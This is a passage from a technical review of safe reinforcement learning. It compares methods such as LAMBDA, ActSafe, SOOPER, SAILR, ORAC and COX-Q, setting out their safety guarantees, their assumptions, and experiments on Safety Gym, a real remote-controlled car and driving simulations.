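$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w + \mu\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

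with $\mu$ for the size of the adjustment. The weight rises only after the estimated cost has exceeded the budget, so the policy can be unsafe while the weight catches up.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting other objects. The agent receives 64-by-64-pixel images from the robot's point of view. Each episode has 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. The last column of the table shows the average cost per step over all of training, converted into a cost per episode.

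| Task | Final reward | Final cost | Cost per episode during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| Point robot, reach goals among more obstacles | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, reach goals | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only method to end up within the budget on all six tasks. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method without a world model, earned more reward on three of them but exceeded the budget on all six. LAMBDA failed to push the box because the box hid the goal from the camera, and it succeeded once As and colleagues made the box partly transparent. When they replaced the highest of the five estimates with the average, the agent found policies that were less safe and earned less reward,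 and it failed at pressing buttons.

During training, though, the average cost was above the budget on every task except the one LAMBDA didn't learn. As et al. acknowledge this limitation and leave safety during learning as an open question. LAMBDA also explores only where its optimistic estimate of reward is high, so it can get stuck in the same way as Safe-UCB.

### ActSafe: uncertainty first, reward later

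ActSafe, from As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, runs in two phases. In the idealised version of the first, the agent looks for the policy whose path through the environment has the most uncertainty, among those in a safe set $S_n$:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi\in S_n}\,\max_{f\in M_n}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

$M_n$ is the set of models that remain plausible given all the data so far. The planner picks a favourable model from this set, as OPAX does. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward over the enlarged safe set.

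The safe set works like SafeOpt's, with whole policies in place of settings. Let $P_n(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost of $\pi$ under any plausible model. A new policy $\pi$ joins the set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

The distance $D$ limits how much more $\pi$ could cost than $\pi'$. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, and $C$ is the highest possible cost per step, then

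$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\sum_t\left[\min(L_c\,\delta_t,\;2C) + H\,C\,\min\left(\frac{L_f\,\delta_t}{\sigma_w},\;1\right)\right].$$

The first term covers the immediate difference in cost, with $L_c$ as the Lipschitz constant of the cost. The second term allows for the worst consequence of reaching a different state, as the factor $H$ does in DOPE's penalty. $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Noise makes the second term smaller because it makes the two actions' results harder to tell apart.

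This test permits only tiny changes. In an episode of 100 steps, with a maximum cost of 1, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise of 0.1, $D$ is about $100{,}000\,\delta$ if the actions differ by $\delta$ at every step. Starting from a policy with one unit of its budget unused, the test could then certify only policies whose actions differ from that policy's by at most about 0.00001.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here the permitted chance of failure), the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After a finite number of episodes $n^*$, the agent also has a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best it could have reached through $m$ rounds of expansion. In this second part of the theorem, the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. The required number of episodes satisfies

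$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \;\ge\; \text{constant}\times\frac{(m+1)\,H^6}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal. The constant depends on the noise, the size of the state and the largest possible reward and cost. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64. For Safety Gym's 1,000 steps, $H^6$ is $10^{18}$, so the theorem establishes that learning finishes eventually and gives no useful estimate of when.

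The assumptions are similar to SafeOpt's. The agent needs at least one policy known to be safe, smooth dynamics and costs, and a valid bound on the norm of the dynamics, which is as hard to obtain as the bound in SafeOpt. The theorem also assumes the reward and cost functions are known, so the agent is uncertain only about the dynamics. Like DOPE's guarantee, this one covers only expected cost.

### A simpler safety test

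Maintaining a set of policies is impractical when a policy is a neural network. The practical version of ActSafe therefore solves

$$\max_\pi\,\max_{f\in Q_n}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in Q_n}J_c(\pi,f')\le d,$$

where $Q_n$ is the current confidence set. A policy is acceptable if it stays within the budget under every plausible model, whether or not it resembles an earlier policy. As and colleagues describe these policies as a subset of the original safe set. That doesn't follow from the definitions, because a policy can pass the new test without being close to any policy certified before. The safety argument survives anyway: if the truth is in $Q_n$, no policy that passes can have a true expected cost above $d$. The continuity that any expansion needs now comes from the model itself.

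In the second phase, expected reward replaces uncertainty in the objective, making it the same as LAMBDA's. The designer decides in advance when to switch. Later methods avoid this choice by combining the two phases.

### Ten episodes on a pendulum and a cartpole

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two small simulated systems, a pendulum and a cartpole (a pole hinged to a sliding cart). The pendulum had to keep its angular speed at or below 6, with a cost budget of 0. Because costs can't be negative, a budget of 0 on expected cost means the limit applies at every step, which makes this a stricter test than most CMDP experiments. The cartpole incurred a cost whenever the cart moved more than 0.5 from the centre, with a budget of 0.75.

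Each algorithm explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan a swing-up, a task it had not practised. ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. OPAX and a version of ActSafe that planned with the average prediction instead of the worst case both incurred costs, but they achieved a higher reward on the swing-up. As and colleagues attribute ActSafe's lower reward to its pessimism.

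Even here, the code differs from the theorem. The planner simulates random paths through the model, treats the one with the highest cost as the worst case, and subtracts a large penalty from the objective if that cost exceeds the budget.

### Safety Gym from camera images

For images, ActSafe trains an ensemble of RSSMs and uses their disagreement $\sigma$ both as the reward for exploring and as the margin for safety. Following MOPO, it replaces the search for the worst model with a penalty, and requires that the expected total of

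$$c(s,a) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s,a)\|$$

stay within the budget. It enforces this with a log barrier, a term in the objective that grows without limit as the estimated cost approaches the budget. The barrier pushes the policy back before it crosses the limit, whereas LAMBDA's weight reacts afterwards.

As and colleagues compared ActSafe with LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag (another agent with a world model) on three Safety Gym tasks, using ten random seeds for each. ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA but earned slightly less reward, and BSRP-Lag was generally worse than both. Results were similar for the four-legged robot on two of the tasks, but every method failed on the third, which was pushing a box.

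Not all of this improvement can be credited to the exploration phase. When As and colleagues replaced the log barrier with LAMBDA's method of adjusting a weight, ActSafe no longer stayed within the budget throughout training, although it earned slightly more reward. ActSafe and LAMBDA also represent uncertainty differently, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

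The case for exploring first is stronger when reward is rare. As et al. removed most of the hints from the three tasks, so that the agent earned reward only at or near the goal. ActSafe violated the constraint only once and did much better than a greedy version that pursued reward from the start.

Another experiment used a cartpole task with rare rewards and a penalty for large actions. Greedy learning and random exploration made no progress. An agent that added an uncertainty bonus to its reward found a useful policy, but ActSafe found a better one, probably because the penalty can offset the bonus, while ActSafe's first phase ignores both reward and penalty.

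OPAX, which also explores without regard to reward, needed 1.25 million steps to learn this cartpole task, whereas ActSafe learned it in a million. ActSafe had less to learn about because its constraint kept the cart near the centre, which is also where the reward happened to be. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover also benefited from its constraint, but by avoiding traps. Neither benefit is guaranteed, and in the cartpole task a constraint that excluded the rewarding states would have hindered learning.

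### What the image version gives up

A neural network with random initial weights contains no information about which actions are safe. Without prior knowledge, As and colleagues argue, guaranteeing safety is impractical. They therefore give every agent in the image experiments a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, to gather data without penalties for unsafe behaviour. This period supplies 4% of the training data. They compare it to an initial period under supervision, which may be realistic for a small robot in a padded laboratory. However, the theorem assumes that the initial policy is already safe, whereas the agent may crash during the warm-up.

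| | Theorem | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible models | every function inside a calibrated band | a few trained networks |
| Safe start | at least one policy known to be safe | 200,000 steps without a safety requirement |
| Worst-case cost | the maximum over all plausible models | predicted cost plus $\lambda$ times disagreement |
| Size of the margin | follows from the norm bound | $\lambda$, which the user tunes |

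The true environment is almost certainly not identical to any of the few networks, so the central condition of the safety proof fails. The penalty could still make the test safe if $\lambda$ times the disagreement were always larger than the error it represents. As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune and don't claim to meet this condition.

Training in a simulator can replace the warm-up. In another experiment, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in one version of a Safety Gym task and then moved to a version with a different motor or a different amount of floor damping. Without the penalty and the log barrier, it didn't always make the move safely. The penalty improved safety but sometimes reduced reward. The designer still has to judge how much the simulator differs from reality, because $\lambda$ has to be large enough to cover the difference.

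### How well disagreement tracks real error

An exploration bonus only needs to rank situations correctly, so the agent would visit the same places in the same order even if every disagreement between its networks were ten times too small. A safety margin also has to be the right size. ActSafe uses disagreement for both the bonus and the margin, so if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the agent has no incentive to investigate it and no safety margin against the error.

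Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well disagreement between networks matches the ranking and size of prediction errors in a published world model of a four-legged robot. The model's five networks share most of their weights. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 predicted steps, but it was far too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would fall within it. Only 16% did at one step, and 4.6% at 100 steps.

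To reach 68% coverage, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single value of $\lambda$ can correct both. The problem arose partly because the published code fed the average prediction back into all five networks after each step, which stopped their differences from accumulating. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps to 33%. Singh studied one robot and trained no policy, so the consequences for an agent's behaviour remain unknown.

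Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with image models in *Biased Dreams*. They tested RSSMs, the type that LAMBDA and ActSafe use, on four simulated control tasks. They started the model in unfamiliar states, let it imagine 50 steps, and compared the imagined body positions with what the simulator produced for the same actions. Disagreement was high at first, as it should be, but quickly fell to the level of familiar states while the actual error kept growing. The imagined path had drifted back towards familiar states, whether or not the simulated body would have gone there. The model also overestimated rewards along these paths.

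The same drift could make a dangerous plan look both familiar and low-cost, though Berger and colleagues didn't measure predicted costs. Their ensemble was five small predictors attached to a single RSSM, whereas ActSafe trains several complete models, whose predictions might disagree for longer. Imagining only 15 steps, as LAMBDA does, leaves less time for drift, but the critics still have to estimate everything after that.

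A change in the environment can even lower disagreement while error rises. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a different kind of image model on a task in which a robot pushes a block. In familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead and fell to 0.22 by step 15. Making the floor slippery raised the error to 2.79 times its usual size but lowered disagreement to 0.77 times its usual level. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level.

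The networks had learned to predict the block's next position without using its previous motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed that motion from the input, the predictions were about as accurate as before, even on the slippery floor, where the motion was needed to infer the friction. Friction had been constant in the training data, so inferring it would not have improved the predictions during training. Training more networks on the same data probably wouldn't help, because they wouldn't use the motion either. The experiment used only three networks, with much less training than the original model, but the original also didn't use the motion.

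*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) likewise finds that disagreement ranks errors well only near the training data. For a similar image model, Khan and Šiljak quote a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 in situations that a trained policy reaches and 0.027 under random actions. This is a problem for ActSafe because its first phase deliberately leaves familiar situations.

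Conformal prediction bases the margin on measured errors rather than a network's estimate of its own uncertainty. The designer sets aside some real transitions, measures the model's error on each, and uses a high quantile of these errors as the margin. With 99 such transitions, the error on the next one has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest error, provided that the next transition comes from the same distribution. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies this method to planning with a world model learned from images.

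An exploring agent breaks that condition by design. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) points out that once an agent selects its actions differently, the relevant errors are those in the situations it now reaches. A margin measured during ActSafe's warm-up would therefore lose its guarantee once the agent started seeking out uncertainty. *Pixels to Proofs* deals with this by gathering calibration data from varied starting points and goals, and by keeping the planner inside the region that most of those data cover. This makes the margin more trustworthy, but it also keeps the agent away from the states that ActSafe's first phase is meant to explore.

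## A race car with a cautious policy to fall back on

ActSafe has to evaluate a whole policy before an episode starts, and nothing stops the episode if the forecast was wrong. An agent can instead keep checking during the episode and switch to a cautious baseline policy before the cost gets too high. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) develops this approach into an algorithm called SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) and tests it on a real remote-controlled car.

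The baseline policy comes from a simulator or recorded data and is safe but mediocre. SOOPER uses it both as a fallback and as the starting point for learning.

### When the baseline takes over

Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it takes this action and then leaves the rest of the episode to the baseline. It takes the action only if the sum is below the budget $d$:

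$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost before step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. If the action fails the test, the baseline takes over until the episode ends. (The published pseudocode repeats the test at every step, which could return control to the exploring policy, but the safety proof requires a permanent handover.)

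The forecast follows the world model's average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big),$$

where the path starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and continues under the baseline. As in ActSafe, the penalty replaces a search for the worst plausible model. Wendl and colleagues prove that it covers the worst case if $\lambda$ is large enough. Their formula gives 5,940 for a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, an error band of two standard deviations, and a value of 1 for the largest cost and for the kernel's bound. In practice $\lambda$ is a setting that the user chooses.

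Suppose the budget is 5 and the car touches a tyre at step 2, which costs 1. Without discounting, an episode might go like this:

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted cost of the action, then the baseline | Penalty | Sum | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | exploring policy |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | exploring policy |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 | exploring policy |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 | baseline |

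The handover at step 4 comes in time because the sum at step 3 already included the baseline's expected total from step 4 onwards. The expected total for the episode is therefore at most 4.2, averaged over the places where the action at step 3 might have taken the car. The same reasoning applies at every step, so after an action passes the test, the agent can hand over to the baseline at the next step and keep the expected total within the budget. If the first action fails the test, the baseline drives the whole episode, which is within the budget by assumption. If every action passes, the expected total stays below 5 because the forecast can't be negative.

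With a calibrated model, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget with probability at least $1-\delta$. As in DOPE and ActSafe, the guarantee covers only expected cost, so an episode's actual cost could exceed 5 if the car is in an unusually bad place at step 4.

More data shrinks the penalty, so the switch happens less often. If the penalty at step 4 later fell to 0.6, the sum would be 3.8 and the exploring policy could continue. The handover provides some of this data, because the baseline then drives from a place it wouldn't normally visit and the model can be updated with the resulting cost. But more data won't prevent the switch if the baseline's real cost is too high. If that cost were 4.5 from step 4, the sum would be 5.5 even with a perfect model.

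### Free exploration in simulation

Between real episodes, the agent trains its exploring policy inside the world model, where a crash does no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the agent proposes an action that would trigger the switch, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. This rule replaces a cost constraint during training.

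Suppose a route close to the tyres earns 30 before the switch, and the baseline would earn at least another 10. The agent values this route at 40, so it prefers a wider route that earns 45 without a switch, but not one that earns 35. It therefore learns to avoid switching to the baseline only where it can earn more by doing so. Its learning problem also lacks the constraint that makes a CMDP awkward for standard learning methods.

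With $\tilde r$ for this modified reward, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\;+\;(w_1+w_2)\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|,$$

where the coefficient $w_1$ is for exploration and $w_2$ is for expansion.

Exploration means looking for better policies among those already known to be safe, while expansion means enlarging that safe set. SafeOpt has a separate set of options for each, and ActSafe has a separate phase for expansion. SOOPER needs only one bonus, because both require data from places where the model is uncertain. These data improve the reward predictions and reduce the penalty in the switching test, so more policies can run without interruption. The bonus has two coefficients, which come from different parts of the proof, but only their sum affects the agent.

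The penalty on cost only determines where the simulated episode ends. As in DOPE, it is separate from the score, so a larger bonus can't make an uncertain action pass the test.

### A bound that counts every episode

The guarantees for ActSafe's reward concern only the policy at the end of training. An agent could earn nothing for 900 episodes, perform perfectly in the next 100 and still satisfy them. Cumulative regret includes those 900 episodes. If the average regret per episode is 1, for example, at most a tenth of the episodes can have a regret of 10 or more. Bura and colleagues had such a bound for small problems with a list of states, and Wendl and colleagues prove one for continuous states and actions:

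$$R(N) \le \text{constant}\times\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics.

The proof divides the regret into two losses. The first comes from training the exploring policy in an imperfect model. The second comes from the switching rule, which would sometimes interrupt even the best safe policy needlessly. Suppose that this policy, at the point where it has the least to spare, would still leave 0.5 of the budget unused if the baseline took over next. The needless interruptions stop once the total effect of uncertainty on the forecast falls below 0.5. The bound therefore gets worse as this margin shrinks, much as DOPE's bound does with its safety gap.

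Whether the average regret goes to zero depends on $\Gamma$, which itself grows with $N$. If it grows as fast as the seventh root of $N$, the right-hand side grows at least in proportion to $N$ and the bound says nothing useful. The constant is also enormous. The proof relies on the baseline varying its actions at random, so that it occasionally tries something like what the best policy would do, and this introduces the factor

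$$\exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions and $\sigma_a$ is the spread of the baseline's actions. For a car with steering and throttle each between −1 and 1, $D^2$ is 8. Even with a generous spread of 0.5, the factor is about 8.9 million. With a baseline that always does the same thing in the same state, this argument gives no bound at all.

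### Ending the episode or correcting the action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) had already trained an agent on episodes that end when a baseline policy intervenes. Its algorithm, SAILR, estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes a proposed action and then follows the baseline. It intervenes when this probability exceeds that of the baseline's own action by more than a threshold $\eta$. If the baseline would probably fail anyway, SAILR lets the agent continue, because intervening wouldn't help.

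For the learner, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. In the example above, SAILR would value the route close to the tyres at 29 instead of 40, so it would choose the route that earns 35. This suits SAILR's aim of producing a policy that can later run without the baseline. SOOPER's guarantees apply only to the exploring policy and the switch together, so an operator who removed the switch after training would lose them.

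SAILR pays for this when the best policy passes through places where the baseline would intervene. If the learner solves its modified problem perfectly, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P,$$

where $P$ is the discounted probability that the rule would interrupt the best policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most 1 reward per step, the highest possible total is 100, and $P = 0.1$ allows a loss of 20. SAILR can refine its rule as data come in, but Wendl and colleagues object that nobody has given conditions under which $P$ goes to zero.

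Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot and on a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than standard methods for CMDPs. On the runner, though, a simple rule based on the predicted height prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think the rule rejected every action available in some states. A learner can't avoid the penalty once it is in such a state, and it may still learn to go there if the reward earned on the way outweighs the penalty.

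A safety filter makes a smaller correction. If the learner wants to turn the wheels by 20 degrees and only turns of up to 12 degrees are safe, the filter turns them by 12 and the learner carries on. In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, for example, Cai, Zhang and Wang let a learner pursue reward freely in Atari games while a separate "guardian" changes any action that would break the rules.

Correcting one action usually wastes less of an episode than handing over the rest of it, but it is hard to decide which single actions are safe. A car heading for a tyre at full speed may not hit it in the next step but may already be unable to stop in time. Wagener and colleagues point out that many filters assume a safe next state always offers another safe action. SOOPER avoids this assumption by forecasting cost to the end of the episode, but it needs a baseline and a model good enough for that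 forecast. Some filters also leave the learner unable to act safely without them, which is a problem if the filter needs more computing power than the finished robot has.

### Five simulated tasks and a real car

For the main simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained each baseline under one set of physical conditions and then continued training under another. The tasks were a point robot that had to reach goals among obstacles, a race car, a cartpole, a walking humanoid and a two-legged walker. They changed conditions such as pole length, motor strength or floor friction. For the race car, the baseline's simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

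Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO (a CMDP method with no safety guarantee during learning) and a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty weight as LAMBDA does. All the methods started from the same baselines. Each ran with five random seeds, and costs were estimated from batches of 128 episodes. SOOPER's highest average cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, it did about as well as or better than every other method that kept within the budget.

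On the point robot's task, further learning raised the final rewards to roughly two to four times the baseline's, depending on the method. For the humanoid, the final rewards were only about 0.9 to 1.0 times the baseline's, so further learning had little or no benefit.

In another test, the cartpole agent received three consecutive 64-by-64 greyscale images instead of exact positions. SOOPER took its image-processing network from a policy trained under the altered physics and learned its world model from that network's output. Wendl and colleagues report that only SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout. Unlike ActSafe's image version, it didn't need a warm-up period without a safety requirement, because the earlier training supplied a usable policy.

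A baseline can also come from data alone. Wendl and colleagues collected 2 million transitions from an easier version of the point robot's task and used them to train a cautious policy with a cost-constrained version of MOPO. Starting from this policy, SOOPER earned more reward than all the comparison methods and stayed within the budget.

The real car drove to a goal behind three tyres, and the controller chose steering and throttle 60 times per second. Random disturbances and delays in both the controls and the position measurements made the task harder than in simulation. The baseline came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five seeds, SOOPER eventually reached about twice the baseline's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout learning.

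The car could touch some tyres and still satisfy the constraint. The cost of entering the area around a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch incurred a much lower cost than a crash at speed. Leaving the arena also incurred a cost.

Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a baseline trained offline on 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved without violating the constraint. The policy from the simulator had collected these transitions, so the experiment still relied on a simulator for a policy that could collect data without wrecking the car.

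### What each part contributes

When Wendl and colleagues kept the switch but used CRPO to train the exploring policy directly on simulated costs, the agent remained safe. But it learned more slowly and ended up with less reward than SOOPER on all the tasks. This supports the theory, in which the switch keeps the agent safe and the shortened simulated episodes produce a good policy.

Without the early endings, the exploring policy never learned that its plans would trigger the switch, and its costs stayed high on the cartpole and the race car. With the early endings, costs fell during training and the agent used the baseline less and less often.

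The baseline's skill matters too. In one test the point robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one its baseline had practised on. SOOPER learned this task faster than a version of SAILR that started from the same policy but fell back on braking, which was safe but didn't take the robot near the goal. Two agents that learned their exploring policies from scratch failed to learn it within 200 episodes, even though one had the skilled baseline to fall back on.

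The uncertainty weights had the expected effects on the cartpole. A larger $\lambda$ in the cost forecast made the agent stay within its budget more reliably but earn less reward. An intermediate exploration bonus gave the lowest regret, because with too little the agent didn't expand its safe options, and with too much it spent its episodes gathering information. The difference in regret shrank over longer runs, but the user still has to tune the bonus.

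### How much the baseline has to guarantee

SOOPER assumes that the baseline stays within the budget under every model that was plausible before learning began, and that the real dynamics are among those models. If the baseline comes from a simulator, the designer must therefore have an upper limit on the simulator's error. Caution in the simulator doesn't guarantee safety if the real floor is more slippery than the designer allowed for.

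In the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues prepared the baselines with a method called SPiDR, which varies the physics at random during training and adds a cost wherever the variants disagree. To test how much unmodelled disturbance these baselines could tolerate, they added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1. The baselines had trained without such errors, but SOOPER still stayed within the budget on all five tasks. This is encouraging, but it shows only that these baselines were cautious enough for these disturbances.

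A baseline policy that is safe when the car sets off from the starting line may not be safe in every situation. If the exploring policy drives towards a tyre at a speed the baseline has never driven, the baseline may be unable to avoid it. The switching test should prevent this by forecasting a high cost and handing control to the baseline earlier. The safety margin in that forecast depends on how much the networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found it reliable in their experiments, but for the legged robot that Singh studied, the disagreement was far too small compared with the real errors. A margin that is too small would make the switch come too late.

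The regret bound also assumes that, from every state, the baseline costs no more than the best safe policy. Suppose the shortest way to the goal is a narrow gap between two tyres. The best policy can drive through it at an expected cost of 1, but the baseline would incur 6 if it took over at the entrance. With a budget of 5, the switch triggers at the entrance every time, however much data the agent has. The agent stays safe but never uses the gap. Wendl and colleagues say that in such cases SOOPER converges to the best policy among those it can safely reach with this baseline.

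In the paper's own experiment on the point robot's task, the agent reached near-optimal reward with each of three baselines that differed in caution. A very cautious baseline is less of a handicap than one might expect, because the switching test requires low cost in every state. A skilled but reckless baseline could stay within the budget on its own routes and still rule out better ones.

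## Methods that assign optimism and pessimism differently

SOOPER, like LAMBDA and DOPE, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. As and colleagues conjecture that optimism in LAMBDA lets the agent try behaviour that solves the task better, while pessimism makes it robust to model errors. Three other methods use different rules. ORAC explores with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. RAZER is optimistic about uncertainty from lack of knowledge and pessimistic about uncertainty from noise. RH-UCRL is optimistic about its own policy and pessimistic about an opponent's.

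### Optimism about cost while exploring

A limit on expected cost permits rare disasters. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) is stricter because CVaR averages cost over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If 97% of episodes have a cost of 2 and the other 3% have a cost of 20, the expected cost is about 2.5, but the CVaR for the worst 5% is $(3\times 20 + 2\times 2)/5 = 12.8$.

In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Dann and colleagues used optimism to quickly learn policies with a good CVaR. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to problems with a separate cost limit, using an algorithm called ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic).

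McCarthy and colleagues motivate ORAC with a maze that has two paths to the goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the long path always has a cost of 4. The average cost over the worst 5% of episodes (the CVaR) must not exceed 5. If the guard appears in 10% of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 3.8 but a CVaR of 20, so the agent should take the long path. WCSAC, the risk-averse method that ORAC extends, often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path, which it could correct only by taking that path.

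ORAC uses a separate policy to collect data. In each state, the policy it is learning gives a normal distribution over actions, with mean $\mu_T$ and covariance $\Sigma_T$. The exploring policy shifts the mean as follows:

1. Estimate future reward optimistically. $\hat Q_R$ is the average of two critics plus $\beta_R$ times their standard deviation.
2. Estimate the CVaR of future cost optimistically. Several critics each predict the whole distribution of cost as 32 quantiles. ORAC subtracts $\beta_C$ times the critics' disagreement from each quantile, then averages the quantiles for the worst share $\alpha$ to get $\hat Q_C$.
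3. Find the direction $g$ in which a change of action most increases $\hat Q_R - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C$, and move the mean that way:

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\|g\|_{\Sigma_T}}.$$

The number $\delta$ limits the shift and falls from 4 to 0 over training. The multiplier $\bar\lambda$ is supposed to restrain the agent near the limit $d$:

$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C)\big),$$

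where $\lambda$ is the weight that the learned policy currently gives to cost. With $d = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, an estimate of 13 raises the multiplier to 5, and an estimate of 9 lowers it to 1. But the estimate is itself optimistic. If the critics put the CVaR at 12 on average and disagree by 5, then with $\beta_C = 1$ the estimate is 7, the multiplier is 0, and the agent ignores cost at that step. A pessimistic estimate of 17 would have raised the multiplier to 9.

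In the maze, ORAC learned the long path in 8 of 10 runs with the guard at 10%, compared with 3 of 10 for WCSAC. With the guard at 15%, the figures were 10 and 6. The results on two Safety Gym tasks, with a CVaR limit of 10, were less clear:

| Task and worst share | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals, 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Reach goals, 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
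| Press buttons, 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Press buttons, 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

All these differences are within the reported spread. In evaluation runs during training, ORAC generally earned more reward than WCSAC, and early on it also had a lower cost on the goal task. But these runs evaluate the policy that ORAC is learning, so they leave out the cost incurred while exploring.

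### The argument over early violations

Tolerating violations during training can be reasonable when training takes place in a simulator or violations do little damage, because only the final policy matters then. An agent also has to experience costs to estimate them well. On the button task, McCarthy and colleagues found that raising $\beta_C$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the final CVaR from 14.3 to 9.6, perhaps because the agent gathered more useful experience. (A value of 1.5 gave 10.3, and two of the three settings had only four runs.) They state that ORAC aims for safe policies after training and doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

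*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) measured how unsafe exploration was in a driving simulator, counting collisions and driving off the road as unsafe events. It compared ORAC's exploration method with the paper's own algorithm, COX-Q, using the same kind of critics for both. It also included CAL, which learns cost conservatively and does not explore optimistically.

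| Scenario | Unsafe events in training: CAL / ORAC / COX-Q | Collisions in 2,000 tests: CAL / ORAC / COX-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 / 3,215 / 1,665 | 186 / 97 / 99 |
| Intersection | 739 / 3,589 / 1,123 | 23 / 18 / 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 / 3,837 / 1,794 | 36 / 28 / 21 |

ORAC's exploration caused two to three times as many unsafe events as COX-Q's, and its final policy was barely safer in one scenario and less safe in the other two. It also ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking tests, while COX-Q never did. Each method was trained only once, but these gaps are large. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training and the most collisions in tests, which supports a weaker version of McCarthy and colleagues' argument. However, CAL also used different critics, so exploration may not be the reason.

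COX-Q also uses an optimistic cost estimate to choose a direction, but it uses the average estimate to decide how far to go. Where the average estimate is within the limit, it explores towards higher reward. Where the average exceeds the limit, it removes any part of the direction that would raise cost or lower reward. It then takes the longest step that keeps the average estimate within the limit. If that estimate is 8, the limit is 10 and cost rises by 4 per unit of step, the step can be at most 0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't control costs early in training, when the estimates are unreliable. On navigation tasks with rare costs, the critics' initial cost estimates were too low and the agent exceeded its limit.

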